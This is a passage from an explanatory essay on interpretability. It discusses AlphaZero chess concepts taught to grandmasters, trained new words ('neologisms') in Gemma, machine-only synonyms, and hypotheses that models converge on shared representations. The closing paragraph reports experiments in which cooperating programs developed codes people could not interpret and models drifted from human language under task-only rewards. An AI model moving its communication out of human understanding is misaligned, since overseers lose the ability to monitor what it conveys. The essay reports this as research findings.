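| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| all four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which doesn't match their own counts.)

In a puzzle illustrating one concept the players had to learn, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, so the bishop's detour was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight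 and a bishop worth six. White is better after this sacrifice because Black's pawn has advanced, and would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. But for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but it is much less certain than the reported standard error implies.

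The study also had no comparison group that studied other puzzles. The second set may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. They think the second possibility is less likely for top players than for others, because top players already look for unusual ideas.

If the players did learn these concepts, they did so even though Schut and colleagues could describe them only roughly, for instance as manoeuvres that span the whole board. So people may be able to grasp a concept that has no good label. But the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers kept only those that another network could learn from examples.

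Other chess networks may also have unfamiliar concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a grandmaster-level transformer with 270 million weights. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". But this network, like AlphaZero, may discard such information after using it, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show what, if anything, has replaced the human concepts.

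### New words for a model's concepts

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues suggest inventing words for the concepts that people and models don't share. They accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept at length. But a single word is shorter, and people can combine it with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word also discourages people from assuming that a model's concept is the same as a human one. For example, OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a review was positive and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded people that what the unit tracked probably differs from the human concept of sentiment. The paper also cautions that having a word for a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

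Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained such words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). A language model has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers added a new token to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and trained only that token's vector, leaving the original weights unchanged. To train a word for short answers, they took 700 questions and added to each a request that used the new word to ask for a short answer. Each question was paired with examples of short answers, and training adjusted the vector so that the word made such answers more likely.

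They then asked Gemma what one word, which stood for wrong answers, meant. Gemma had seen examples of the word's use but never a definition, and the word's vector had started as a copy of the vector for "single", which has nothing to do with being wrong. Gemma replied that answers described by the word showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

The model could have made up its explanation, so they also ran a "plug-in" test, which replaces the new word in the request with that explanation. A good explanation should affect the answers in much the same way as the word. The table shows how far each version moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%).

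| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions usually worked well, but a stronger model helped write them. Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and the stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one prompt. Gemini may sometimes have based the prompt on how Gemma wrote rather than on what it wrote about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

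When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word it had learned for single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini's median answer length from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because the words affect models in a way that people wouldn't expect.

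The example reveals a weakness in the plug-in test. An explanation can pass because it controls the model, even if people learn nothing from it. But the concept behind "lack" is hardly alien, since anyone can learn in a few seconds that the models treat this ordinary word as a request for a short answer.

Nearly all the trained words stood for concepts that people had chosen, so they can't show whether the method would work for a concept people lack. The closest case was a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can understand this definition, but they couldn't reliably identify such answers by reading them.

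With the new word, Gemma produced a suitable answer 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. However, 63% of its answers to the new word were also short, so it may have learned the word partly as a request for brevity. When the request also included more numbers, very few answers were short, and only 24% met the probability requirement.

### Would capable systems share people's concepts?

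There is also reason to expect networks to use mostly familiar concepts. The researcher John Wentworth has argued since 2021 for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A balloon contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know only a few things about it, such as its size and pressure, because almost everything about the individual molecules averages out before it can affect anything at that distance. Wentworth proposes that most of the world is like this, and that many different kinds of mind would therefore learn the same few summaries. If he is right, people and networks should share many concepts.

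AlphaZero supports this view, since it learned human chess concepts without training on human games. Non-robust features don't refute it, because they are image details that a little blur or noise can destroy, while natural abstractions are summaries that survive at a distance. A network can learn all the natural abstractions and still use other patterns that help with its training task. The hypothesis also concerns concepts about the world, so it doesn't predict that people will recognise the features a network uses to organise its own computation.

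In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As Pierucci and colleagues summarise it, models tend towards the same statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they have different training goals or kinds of data. One way to test this is to give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then check whether each item has the same nearest neighbour in both. For example, the vision model might place aFsparrow's photograph closest to a robin's, and the language model might do the same with their captions.

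Comparing two models' representations can be misleading, because some measures of similarity rise with model size. Suppose two models each represent three animals as vectors of three numbers, and no vector in either model is a weighted sum of the other two. Some matrix will then turn the first model's vectors exactly into the second's, even if the vectors are random. A measure based on how well such a matrix works would give a perfect score.

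In a 2026 re-analysis, Fabian Gröger and colleagues corrected for model size. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the evidence for global agreement between models became much weaker, but the agreement about near neighbours remained. So two models may both place sparrows next to robins and trout next to salmon, but differ in whether they place birds closer to fish or to aeroplanes. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

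Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that people can understand what the models have in common. Images altered to fool one classifier often fool others, which Ilyas and colleagues attributed to different networks learning similar non-robust features that people can't see. Similarly, "lack" meant brevity in both Gemma and Gemini, though both models come from Google and may have learned this from similar data.

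Training can also lead models to settle on shared ways of communicating that people find hard to understand. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which programs had to cooperate on a task and could send each other messages. Some developed codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. In another experiment, models that started with human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task. These are changes in how models communicate, and a strange code can still carry familiar concepts. But training that rewards only whether other models can use a message does not favour the concepts that people find easy to learn.
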